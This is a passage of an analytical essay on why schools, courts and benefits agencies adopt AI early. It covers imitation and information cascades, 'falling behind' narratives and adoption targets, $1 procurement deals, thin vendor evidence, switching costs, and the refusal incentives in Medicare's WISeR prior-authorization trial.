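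They suggest that something similar may have happened among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village in the 1940s. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the maize tasted worse. Yield was easy to measure, but people had to eat the maize to judge its taste. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it judged an AI tool by processing times, which fall as soon as the tool goes live, while wrongful refusals come to light slowly.

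Offices tend to announce the tools they launch, but rarely the ones they looked at and turned down. The 2021 review describes a model in which people see how many others adopted a product but not how many declined it, and don't know how many decided before them. In a large population, a cascade of adoption then becomes almost certain, whether the product is good or bad. It helps to know roughly how many others have had the chance to decide, because a low number of adopters then suggests that many declined.

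Even full publication of results covers only what somebody has tried. If the first counties report decent results from the AI tool, every county may settle on it and never learn that a one-page checklist would have done better. Publishing rough early results can also do harm, because one weak pilot released before any county has decided can set off a cascade that the counties' own tests would have prevented. That risk is absent once a cascade is under way, because the counties' choices have already stopped conveying new information.

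This fragility helps to distinguish a cascade from the other mechanisms. Conformity based on sanctions or a wish to fit in gets stronger as more people join, while a cascade stays as weak as the evidence that started it. If offices drop a tool after one credible bad evaluation, they had probably believed it worked. Legitimacy or reputation is a better explanation if they keep the tool and stop mentioning the evaluation. The spread of Epic's sepsis tool through US hospitals looks a little like a cascade, although hospitals may have chosen it because they already bought software from Epic.

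### Evidence from city governments

Some of the best-known evidence on imitation among public bodies comes from civil service reform, which made US cities hire officials by examination instead of political loyalty. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied its spread between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the reform quickly where their state required it and slowly elsewhere. Among cities free to choose, characteristics such as the make-up of the population helped to predict adoption until about 1915, which suggests that early adopters had particular problems to solve. After that, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were by then adopting the reform because it had come to be expected of a proper city government.

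Researchers reach that conclusion by elimination. When a city's measured needs no longer explain its choice, they attribute the choice to legitimacy, but the cause could also be something they left out. For example, *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine, 2024) uses data on more than 1,000 municipal governments to argue that city employees wanted the job protections that came with the reform, and drove its adoption where they had enough political influence. Researchers studying AI could also mistake another cause for imitation. If ten counties buy the same tool in the same year, they may be copying each other, or the same salesperson may have visited all ten.

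In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate the rival explanations by examining three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to coercion by their states. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. If AI adoption follows the same pattern, imitation will matter most in the first few years of a new kind of tool, when there is least evidence about whether it works.

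### Evidence from companies

Studies of companies come closer to showing what imitators gain. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) examined 100 of the largest US industrial companies. It counted the press articles that linked each one with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment, which were fashionable management techniques in the early 1990s. Companies can talk about a technique without using it, so the study also used other researchers' interviews to identify 36 companies that had made a serious effort to implement total quality management. It compared both measures with profitability, chief executives' pay, and reputation in *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, directors and analysts.

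The techniques made no measurable difference to profitability over three to five years, and over one year the companies whose press coverage focused most on them did somewhat worse. Yet the same companies became more admired, after allowing for their size, profits and earlier reputation. Those that had implemented total quality management scored about 0.35 points higher by 1995 than otherwise similar companies, on a rating with a standard deviation of 0.88. Press coverage was associated with a better reputation even after Staw and Epstein accounted for implementation. Chief executives of companies linked with the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, though not more long-term pay such as stock options.

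Ping Wang (2010) found a similar pattern for information technology in a study of 109 large US companies and eight fashionable technologies, including data warehouses, e-commerce and customer relations software. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang reports that a 1% increase in press mentions of a company alongside a fashionable technology was associated with a 0.52% higher reputation score the next year, even if the company had not invested in the technology. Each $1 million invested was associated with an extra 0.66 points on the 1-to-10 reputation scale. That relationship can't hold over a wide range of investment, since $14 million would then lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

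Wang's results on performance are less negative than Staw and Epstein's. Companies that the press merely associated with a fashionable technology performed no better than others. Those that invested in it did worse at first but better in the long run, so a fashionable technology can still be a good investment. A company mostly bears the early losses itself, through lower profits, but when a benefits office goes through the same learning period, much of the harm falls on claimants.

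### How far the older evidence applies to AI

None of these studies observed AI in a school, court or agency, so their numbers should not be applied to those settings. A county director has no stock options and usually no large bonus, although launching an AI tool might still help her get a better job. Total quality management was a loose set of ideas about running a company, whereas a claims tool produces outputs that someone can check against a doctor's assessment. Current AI systems can also do much more than a data warehouse could, so the finding that fashionable techniques did not improve performance is a poor guide to whether AI will.

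The finding on reputation seems more likely to apply to public bodies. Observers admired companies for their link to a modern technique without waiting to learn whether it had worked, and people who judge public bodies have even less evidence because they have no profit figures to check their impressions against. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* treats bandwagons as likely where the gains from an innovation are difficult to quantify. Gains are harder to quantify in essay marking and disability assessment than in a factory. Still, this only makes imitation a plausible cause of early AI adoption.

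### When copying is sensible

A small office with no statistician may be right to copy a large one. Its own test might use 50 claims while the large office's used 5,000, and repeating work that someone else has done well wastes public money.

Copying works well when the peers decided independently. Suppose that three counties each bought the tool after a favourable result from their own test, which is right 60% of the time, without knowing what the others had done. The odds that the tool works are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. A fourth county whose own test was unfavourable would still put the chance that it works at 69%, compared with 53% in the cascade. For this reason, Bikhchandani and colleagues see a benefit in having some early decision-makers choose without seeing what others do. A state government could arrange this by asking its first few counties to submit their decisions,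 with reasons, before it published any of them.

One well-informed peer can be more informative than several who know little. If a single neighbour bought the tool after an evaluation that is right 90% of the time, the fourth county would put the chance that the tool works at 86%, despite its own bad result. The neighbour must also have similar cases and be willing to admit failure. An office that bought the tool to look modern, or whose director staked her reputation on it, is unlikely to report problems with it.

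The director could find out most of this by calling the two counties and asking what error rates they measured, on which claims, and whether either made its decision before hearing about the other's. If neither county can give her an error rate, her only evidence is still the vendor's sample files.

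## The story of falling behind and official targets for adoption

Suppose the director calls both counties and neither can give her an error rate. She may still feel unable to wait, because ministers, vendors and conference speakers keep telling her that institutions which delay will fall behind. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other institutions are adopting AI.
2. Early adopters gain a lead that latecomers cannot recover.
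3. Testing before launch takes time, which costs an institution its lead.
4. So an institution should adopt now.

The fear of falling behind makes sense for some companies, because a firm that wins customers early can use their money and data to stay ahead. Schools, courts and agencies seldom compete for customers, so we need to check whether the argument holds for them.

### Whether a public body can fall behind

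It is usually true that other institutions are adopting AI, but "adopting" can mean using it to transcribe a court's hearings or to draft its rulings. Roughly half of recent US federal uses fall into a category that includes finance, human resources and facilities management, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026). The director needs to know how many offices like hers let a tool settle disability claims, and whether they decided independently or followed one another.

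The claim that early adopters gain a lasting lead is much weaker. Litigants mostly have to use the court that has jurisdiction, and can't move a case just because the next county has better software, though a few commercial courts compete for international disputes. Some schools compete for pupils, but a school that starts marking essays with AI two years after its neighbour can later get anything it lost by waiting.

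Rapid progress in AI also gives offices a reason to wait, although people often cite it as a reason to hurry. An office that buys in two years' time will get a more capable model and can ask early adopters what went wrong. Digitising records and training staff does take years, and that work remains useful when the model changes, but an office can do both without using AI to decide whom to refuse.

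A lasting lead is more plausible for a country's AI industry. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) argues that nations leading in AI will increasingly shape global markets and technological standards. Public bodies can get drawn into that race as customers. Sanchez-Graells's *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* quotes the British plan's advice that government use its buying power to "catalyse private sector adoption". A council that buys early might well help British AI companies, but that doesn't help the person whose application it wrongly refuses.

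Testing takes time, but often less than people fear. The benefits office could run the tool on old claims while its lawyers negotiate the contract. It could then run the tool on live cases without letting the output affect them, which is called shadow testing. Canada's strategy lists low AI literacy and low trust as the main constraints on adoption, not testing. A good test result is one way to earn trust.

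### Learning by doing and the harm of waiting

Supporters of early adoption have a better argument than the fear of falling behind. Some problems appear only in live use, and people suffer while an institution prepares. Sidhu and Merluzzi describe a Wisconsin department that used AI to cut waiting times for the licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need before they can work. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and the additional licences were worth an estimated $54 million in extra wages. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, since more people may have applied, but nurses do lose pay while they wait for a licence.

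Whether to test first depends on how the harm of delay compares with the harm of launching a bad tool. Let $p$ be the chance that the tool is better than the caseworkers. If it is better, it prevents $g$ wrong decisions a month, and if it is worse, it adds $b$. The test delays the launch by $D$ months, and a bad tool would run for $T$ months before anyone noticed and stopped it. Assuming that the test gives the right answer, the office should test first when

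$$(1-p)\,b\,T > p\,g\,D$$

Say the office decides 500 claims a month and its caseworkers get 20% wrong. A good tool gets 12% wrong and a bad one 30%, so $g$ is 40 and $b$ is 50. With a three-month test, and a year before anyone notices a bad tool, launching untested is better only if the office is more than 83% sure that the tool is good. Other assumptions move that threshold:

| Situation | How sure the office must be to skip the test |
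|---|---|
| Three-month test, bad tool runs for a year | 83% |
| Test delays the launch by only one month | 94% |
| Monitoring catches a bad tool after three months | 56% |
| Faster decisions are worth another 100 prevented errors a month | 59% |

A severe backlog can justify adopting AI sooner, and so can good monitoring. Learning by doing works only if mistakes come to light quickly. A pupil given an absurd mark may complain the same week, but an error in a ruling may take years to emerge on appeal. A claimant who is wrongly refused may just give up, and then the office learns nothing from having launched the system.

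### Why launches are easier to hear about than failures

A director who reads the news will overestimate how well other institutions are doing. Suppose 100 offices run pilots and 40 go well. If nine in ten of the successful offices publicise their results, but only one in ten of the others do, she will hear of 36 successes and 6 disappointments. The success rate will look like 86% when it is 40%. Some failures are too public to hide, such as the Los Angeles schools chatbot, but an office that lets a trial lapse has no reason to publicise it.

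The sociologist Everett Rogers described a related problem among researchers in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962 and revised several times. He called it "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering or rejecting it. He thought it arose partly because successful innovations leave more evidence to study than rejected ones, and partly because organisations promoting an innovation often paid for the research. Talk of an "adoption gap" can contain the same assumption, since low use is a shortfall only if more use would be better.

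In 1997, E. Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller explained how a story about a technology can organise people before they have much experience of it. They called such a story an "organizing vision", a community's shared idea of how organisations should use a new information technology. Vendors, consultants, journalists and early users build the vision together. It gives people an account of what the technology is for, makes buying it look justified, and attracts money and staff. Without some shared idea, few institutions would try anything new. But a vision can also spread because of a catchy phrase, such as "robot judge".

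### Estonia's robot judge and Albania's AI minister

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge for small claims. Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog* repeated the report and described the robot judge as an official project of the justice ministry. Law360 Canada's headline for Canadian lawyers, *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, made the launch sound close. MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* described the project and placed Malta "some years behind Estonia" in digital development. *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, by the Indonesian legal scholars Ramadhan and Setiawati, used the robot judge as a case study.

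The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), published almost three years after the Wired article, calls the article misleading and says that the public sector never had such a project, or even the ambition. The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and anonymise rulings. It also planned to automate payment orders, a simple procedure with a few defined steps that accounts for about half of civil cases. It did not rule out using AI to assist judges later.

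It is unknown whether any court changed its plans because of the story. But an administrator who read the reports and missed the denial would have thought her court had fallen behind a system that did not exist. Estonia's actual projects mostly involved clerical or rule-bound work, which is much easier to check than a judgment.

Albania's government also claimed a first in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the chatbot Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun by helping people use the state's online services. Choosing between bids often takes judgement, so Rama was promising to delegate judgement to AI. The EU Institute for Security Studies saw the appointment as a bold attempt to showcase innovation (EUISS, 2025). Rama had already said, in remarks reported by Tirfax News, that AI would power 95% of the procurement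 process by 2026 and that Albania would then "set the standard" on integrity.

In February 2026 Diella won an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. But Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported that same month that Diella was still technically a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. That October, ABC News Albania's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that AI would come into use in procurement that autumn. By November Rama was aiming to run procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026), and Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

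Diella's first year looks more like ceremonial adoption than premature delegation. The government has made a famous promise, though, and may feel bound to keep it whatever the tests find. Albania has a serious reason to try AI, because a corrupt human process is a low standard to beat. But if an official writes a tender so that only one company can meet it, even a system that scores bids impartially will choose that company. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted when the article appeared in August, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question.

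### How the story becomes an instruction

Governments also respond to the fear of falling behind by writing AI adoption into job descriptions and setting deadlines for it. In April 2025, the US government changed the role of agencies' chief AI officers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Rogers had used "change agent" for someone who steers people towards the choices the agent's organisation wants. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, justified the new policies by pointing to a "widening gap in adopting AI", which he blamed largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

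The change was smaller than that language suggests. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, notes that the new memo on AI use, M-25-21, closely follows the Biden administration's guidance, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes a similar point. Chief AI officers still have to reduce the risks of higher-impact AI, and the memo sets minimum practices for it. But the same officer now has to promote adoption and also hold back dangerous projects. Agencies must also assess their "AI adoption maturity", and stopping a bad tool may look like a lack of progress.

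In January 2025, the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which told the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in the government's response that the race was speeding up. A year later, the government said it wanted Britain to be the "fastest adopting AI country in the G7" and counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. Li (2026), in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, asks whether that progress has brought tangible economic gains.

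One of the British projects is a tool to help planners decide applications for building work. The government published a tender in November 2025, with regional trials due by May 2026 and the tool due to be ready for national use in 2027. It first wants to halve the time taken to decide the simplest applications, and eventually to make decisions almost instant. Starting with simple cases and running trials are sensible precautions, but officials chose the year for national use before the trials had produced any results, which makes it harder to change course if the trials go badly. In the same update, the government promises to scale "proven" tools and describes an £11 million fund for AI assurance, so it clearly sees a need for evidence.

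Under a strategy published in March 2025, Canada's federal departments must consider using AI whenever they propose a new initiative, and a central unit tracks adoption and its effects (The Logic, 2025). The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* warns of "real risks and opportunity costs if we fail to adapt". But Stephen Burt, the government's chief data officer, told Global News that officials were "still plumbing" how far AI would deliver specific savings.

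The national strategy of June 2026 widened the push. It describes a "major adoption gap" between Canada, where 8% of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, and Germany, at 26%, and the leading Nordic countries, at 29 to 42%. It aims to raise business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. That target doesn't cover public bodies, but the strategy promises to speed up federal purchasing and delivery of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. Critics had already objected that spring. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and social-assistance breakdowns from earlier automated systems.

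### What goes wrong when governments count tools

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Sidhu and Merluzzi object to treating such a number as a measure of success, because it doesn't measure whether people get better service. A meeting summariser and a fraud model that affects thousands of families can each count as one use. An agency can also raise its total by splitting one system into several entries.

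Counting AI tools can even reward bad management. Suppose an agency with ten tools tests them all and switches off two that prove unreliable, leaving eight. Another agency starts with ten, buys five more without testing any of them, and reports fifteen. A minister worried about falling behind might then take the first agency's lower count as evidence that it is behind, even though the count fell because the agency removed unreliable tools.

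Sidhu and Merluzzi would measure faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials and shorter waits instead, and would call a system a failure if it caught more fraud but cut off eligible people. Wrongful denials are the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to re-examine the refused cases. Counting AI tools takes almost no work, which helps explain why governments do it.

An inventory is still useful for other purposes. Canada published its first public register of federal AI in November 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) says the register will inform the public and help departments avoid duplicating work. CJME reports that it lists more than 400 systems, some still at the research stage, with details such as each system's purpose and whether a vendor built it. If registers like this also gave measured error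 rates and kept abandoned projects listed, the director could look up failures that nobody announced.

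## How buying and selling AI rewards early adoption

Even if a director could look up other offices' failures, the buying process tends to put the purchase before the test. It usually starts with a budget. Suppose the vendor promises the invented benefits office that its tool will do the work of ten caseworkers, so the council cuts £400,000 from next year's staffing. If the office then tests the tool and finds that it makes more mistakes than the staff, the director has to ask for the £400,000 back, and some of the caseworkers may already have left. If the council had waited for the test before cutting the posts, a bad result would have cost it only the money spent on the test.

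### One-dollar offers

A very low price makes it even easier to buy first. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, launched a programme called OneGov to negotiate technology prices for all agencies at once. That August, the GSA made OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise available for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within a week, it had a $1 deal for Anthropic's Claude that covered all three branches of government, including the courts (GSA, 2025). A September deal with xAI gave agencies an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions (GSA, 2025). FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which gave about 3.4 million people access.

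There is a good case for these offers. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is out of date. A year at $1 lets an agency find out whether a chatbot is useful before it spends much money. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports that agency technology leaders still supported the programme after nearly a year, although some found it confusing.

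But a cheap year is a trial only if somebody collects results, and a $1 price gives nobody a reason to. A large purchase at least makes the finance department ask what the money will achieve. OneGov's chatbots are general assistants, so buying one does not delegate any judgement. The risk comes later, when a caseworker starts asking the chatbot which claims to refuse, although her agency has never tested it for that task.

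Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the real costs of such deals come after the promotion ends, when staff depend on the product and the agency has lost its bargaining power. Ask Sage, a competitor, argued in a formal protest that very low first-year prices, with no clear prices for later years, could reduce competition when the deals end, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*.

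After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the US government and offered it a "free" security upgrade. Dudley (2026), who investigated that offer for the news organisation ProPublica, compares the government's AI deals with it in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* and concludes that such offers are never really free.

The terms of the first renewal were milder than the critics feared. GSA (2026) announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting that October, with a 50% discount on usage charges. It has no minimum order, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying. But an agency whose staff built ChatGPT into their work during the year of $1 access will now pay for all of that use.

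GSA also credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings but doesn't explain how it calculated them. If the figure measures discounts from list prices, it overstates the savings, because a discount saves money only when the agency would otherwise have paid full price.

### Evidence from the seller

Before signing a contract, a buyer will usually ask whether the product works, and the easiest answer to get is the vendor's. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by EdReports, a reviewer of teaching materials, examined what ten US providers of school materials publish about their AI products. EdReports chose four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies, whose products have uses ranging from drafting worksheets to scoring pupils' work. Only one of the ten cited evidence from an outside evaluator about how its AI tool affected pupils' results.

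The others did make claims about quality. Nearly all used some version of "trusted by teachers", usually without saying how anyone had measured that trust. Several cited their membership of alliances for responsible AI, which publish principles but do not test products. Some advertised an older product's new AI features on the same page as research on the original product. That research may be sound, but evidence that a reading course worked in 2019 does not show whether a chatbot the publisher added in 2025 works.

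EdReports used only public material, so some of these companies may have had better unpublished evidence. Ten companies is also a small sample. But good evidence on AI in schools is scarce in general. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found only 20 strong causal studies published by September 2025, with mixed results for pupils' own use of AI. A school that insisted on such evidence would have had to turn down most products.

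Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to evaluate AI products themselves. Companies can treat a model's design and test results as trade secrets, and EdReports found that many did not disclose which model their product used. Without that information, a school cannot tell whether two competing essay-marking products use the same model, or whether a product still uses the same model as last year.

An outside assessor could help, but it matters who pays. Dudley reports that the US government relies on supposedly independent assessors to check the security of cloud services, and that the companies being assessed pay them. An assessor who fails too many clients risks losing work to a more lenient one. The same incentive would apply to an assessor checking whether a benefits tool was accurate. The office could weaken the incentive by choosing the assessor itself and charging the vendor a fixed fee,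 whatever the result. In education, a grant programme run by the organisation Accelerate has begun to pair AI learning tools with outside researchers.

### AI inside software the office already owns

Vendors sometimes add AI to software that an agency bought for another purpose, so the agency makes no separate purchase at which it could ask for evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four departments and agencies. In one, the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that nobody had requested. That chatbot is fairly harmless, but it would be more harmful if a vendor added a suggested decision on every claim to a benefits office's casework software.

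Existing contracts can also prevent an agency from requiring tests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help draft plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. FEMA would have missed its deadlines if it had negotiated a new contract, so it used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

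Some school districts have started to control which AI tools their schools use. New York City requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, and Chicago began blocking unapproved outside AI products from its network in December 2025, according to Education Week (2026). A block on new products may miss a new feature in an approved one, so a district would also need vendors to announce AI features in advance and keep them switched off until it approves them.

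### The cost of leaving

Once staff use a tool, its faults have to be more serious before the office will replace it, because switching costs money. Suppose a rival tool would cost a benefits office £200,000 a year, plus a one-off £150,000 to retrain staff and transfer records. Over three years, the rival would cost £750,000, so the current vendor can charge up to £250,000 a year before the office would save money by leaving. The cost of switching also protects a vendor whose tool costs no more than the rival's but makes more mistakes. Test results are therefore more likely to change the office's decision before it buys a tool than after.

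Habit also makes it harder for agencies to give up an AI tool. Tillipman doubts that the OneGov deals tie agencies to one product technically, but says most people stay with what they have because switching is such a nuisance. If an agency withdraws an official tool, staff may also turn to unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

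Agencies can still stop using an AI tool after adopting it. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because it did not improve on existing ones enough to justify its cost. But officials did not record what they had learned, although the department had several similar projects. FEMA staff found that an AI model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They kept the vendor for another year and did not document the problem either, so other FEMA teams on the same contract may have to discover it themselves.

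### How Medicare's WISeR programme works

Vendors usually profit from the sale, but under one US health programme the vendor also profits when a request for treatment is refused. The traditional form of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies now review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment there, including steroid injections for back pain.

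GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) describes how the company reviews treatments for Medicare. A doctor can send the patient's records to the company before treatment and ask for approval, known as prior authorisation, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company uses AI to help assess whether the treatment is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules. This is a judgement task because it means weighing one patient's records against general criteria. If the company approves the request, Medicare generally pays. Only a clinician can refuse a request, and the doctor can then resubmit it any number of times or ask to discuss it with another clinician. If Medicare then denies the claim, the patient or doctor can appeal.

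CMS normally has regional contractors review Medicare claims and pays them for the cost of their work. But it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A company loses its payment for a refusal that is reversed on appeal. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that score low on speed and accuracy, but only by 5 to 10%.

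### The government's case for WISeR

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, which can encourage unnecessary treatment. Even critics such as Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, set out this argument. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and notes that private Medicare plans already use AI in their reviews. WISeR leaves the coverage rules unchanged and requires the same documents as before, only earlier. Paying by results also means taxpayers don't buy software that finds no waste.

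The choice of treatments strengthens the case. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) describes them all as low-value care, although some patients might benefit, and says the six states had long used them at high rates.

WISeR quickly changed what doctors did. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) compares the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than trends elsewhere would have predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Treatments outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The case for WISeR depends on whether the missing care was wasteful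 or necessary, which the researchers could not tell.

### What the WISeR records show

EFF sued CMS for documents in March 2026. The first batch, about 1,000 pages, shows that CMS kept its launch date despite warnings from doctors and a vendor. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that it would go live with software it had not finished or fully tested, and would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer wrote that because CMS would not move the date, "auto-affirming is the only path available". EFF (2026) reports that some features were still unfinished in April.

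Automatic approval was a sensible fallback because it kept the untested software from refusing anyone, but patients still faced delays. Innovaccer's online portal missed its opening date in January and an extended deadline in February, and doctors in Ohio described patients in pain who waited weeks for an answer.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces a second batch of more than 800 pages, which followed in October. The batch includes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) goes through these letters. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters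 at all. CMS told Virtix Health, which covers Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. The companies for New Jersey and Arizona mostly blamed a rushed start and said that they had fixed most of the problems.

Many of these failures have little to do with AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some delays to the Ohio portal and a billing mismatch in Arizona. The letters also show that CMS was supervising its contractors, and they do not establish that anyone lost necessary treatment.

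Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean either that most of the requests were wasteful or that the companies were refusing care to make money, and only an independent check of the refused cases could show which. EFF asked for any tests of the AI's accuracy or bias, but the records released by September left important questions about the systems unanswered.

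Congress has so far left the trial programme running. GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### What a wrongful refusal could earn

A hypothetical calculation shows how the payment rule affects a company's incentives. Assume that a treatment costs Medicare $5,000, that the patient needs it, and that the company receives 20% of averted spending. If it approves the treatment, it earns nothing. If it refuses and the refusal stands, it earns $1,000. Let $q$ be the chance that an appeal or resubmission reverses the refusal, and $F$ a penalty for each reversal. The company's expected gain from refusing is then

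$$1{,}000\,(1-q) - qF$$

| If the refusal is reversed, the company | 10% reversed | 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loses its fee, as under WISeR | $900 | $500 |
| Loses its fee and pays $1,000 | $800 | $0 |
| Loses its fee and pays $9,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |

Under WISeR's rule, the company never loses money on a wrongful refusal. The largest cut for a poor quality score would only reduce its $900 payment to $810. A penalty could make wrongful refusals unprofitable, but it would have to be very large if few patients challenge their refusals.

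The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing cases and the damage to a company's reputation. CMS has divided the trial into two three-year agreements, so a company that wants the second has a reason to behave well during the first. The table therefore shows an incentive, but it is not evidence that any company has refused care for profit.

### Contract terms that could help

Reformers often suggest paying vendors for outcomes, and guidance from the Office of Management and Budget strongly encourages agencies to base contracts on performance. WISeR already pays vendors for an outcome, but that outcome is lower spending, and a refusal lowers spending whether it is right or wrong. CMS could instead pay a base fee for each review and adjust it according to how often independent doctors agreed with the vendor's decisions. The doctors would have to check approvals as well as refusals, or the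 vendor could protect its pay by approving everything.

Random checks would also make penalties work better. In the hypothetical case, if 10% of patients win a reversal and independent doctors catch the error in a fifth of the remaining cases, the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 28%. The penalty needed to remove the profit falls from $9,000 to about $2,600. The checks would also protect patients who are too ill or tired to appeal.

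A right to test is most valuable when the contract grants it before the first payment. The same federal guidance advises agencies to test systems before awarding a contract, using data the vendor cannot see. The US Defense Department's Maven programme gave small contracts to several AI vendors, which let it compare the vendors before committing to larger contracts. A county office may not be able to afford that, but a state could run the comparison once for all its counties. The contract should also let the buyer publish the results. FEMA failed to obtain the data rights it needed to share one model's outputs with state partners.

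To be able to leave the contract, the office needs its records in a format that another system can read, a renewal price fixed at the start, and the right to end the contract if the tool fails an agreed test. Contract terms can't bring back caseworkers who have left or restore the skills of those who have forgotten how to assess a claim. The office could maintain these skills by having caseworkers decide a share of claims without the tool every month, which would also provide new cases for comparing their decisions with the tool's.

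In the autumn of 2026, GSA issued a standard AI clause to put some protections into all new contracts. The clause became mandatory on 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026) collected reactions in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Tillipman said "hallelujah" because GSA had removed most of the draft's references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered unworkable. She also welcomed clearer limits on what vendors can do with information about how the government uses their products. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement on the drafts, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, feared that parts of it would discourage companies from selling to the government.

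The clause lets the government evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that EFF's legal director said she could not define. It also requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor could do this and still supply an inaccurate tool, so an agency that needs a particular error rate on its own claims has to write that rate into the contract.

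## Automation bias and the limits of human review

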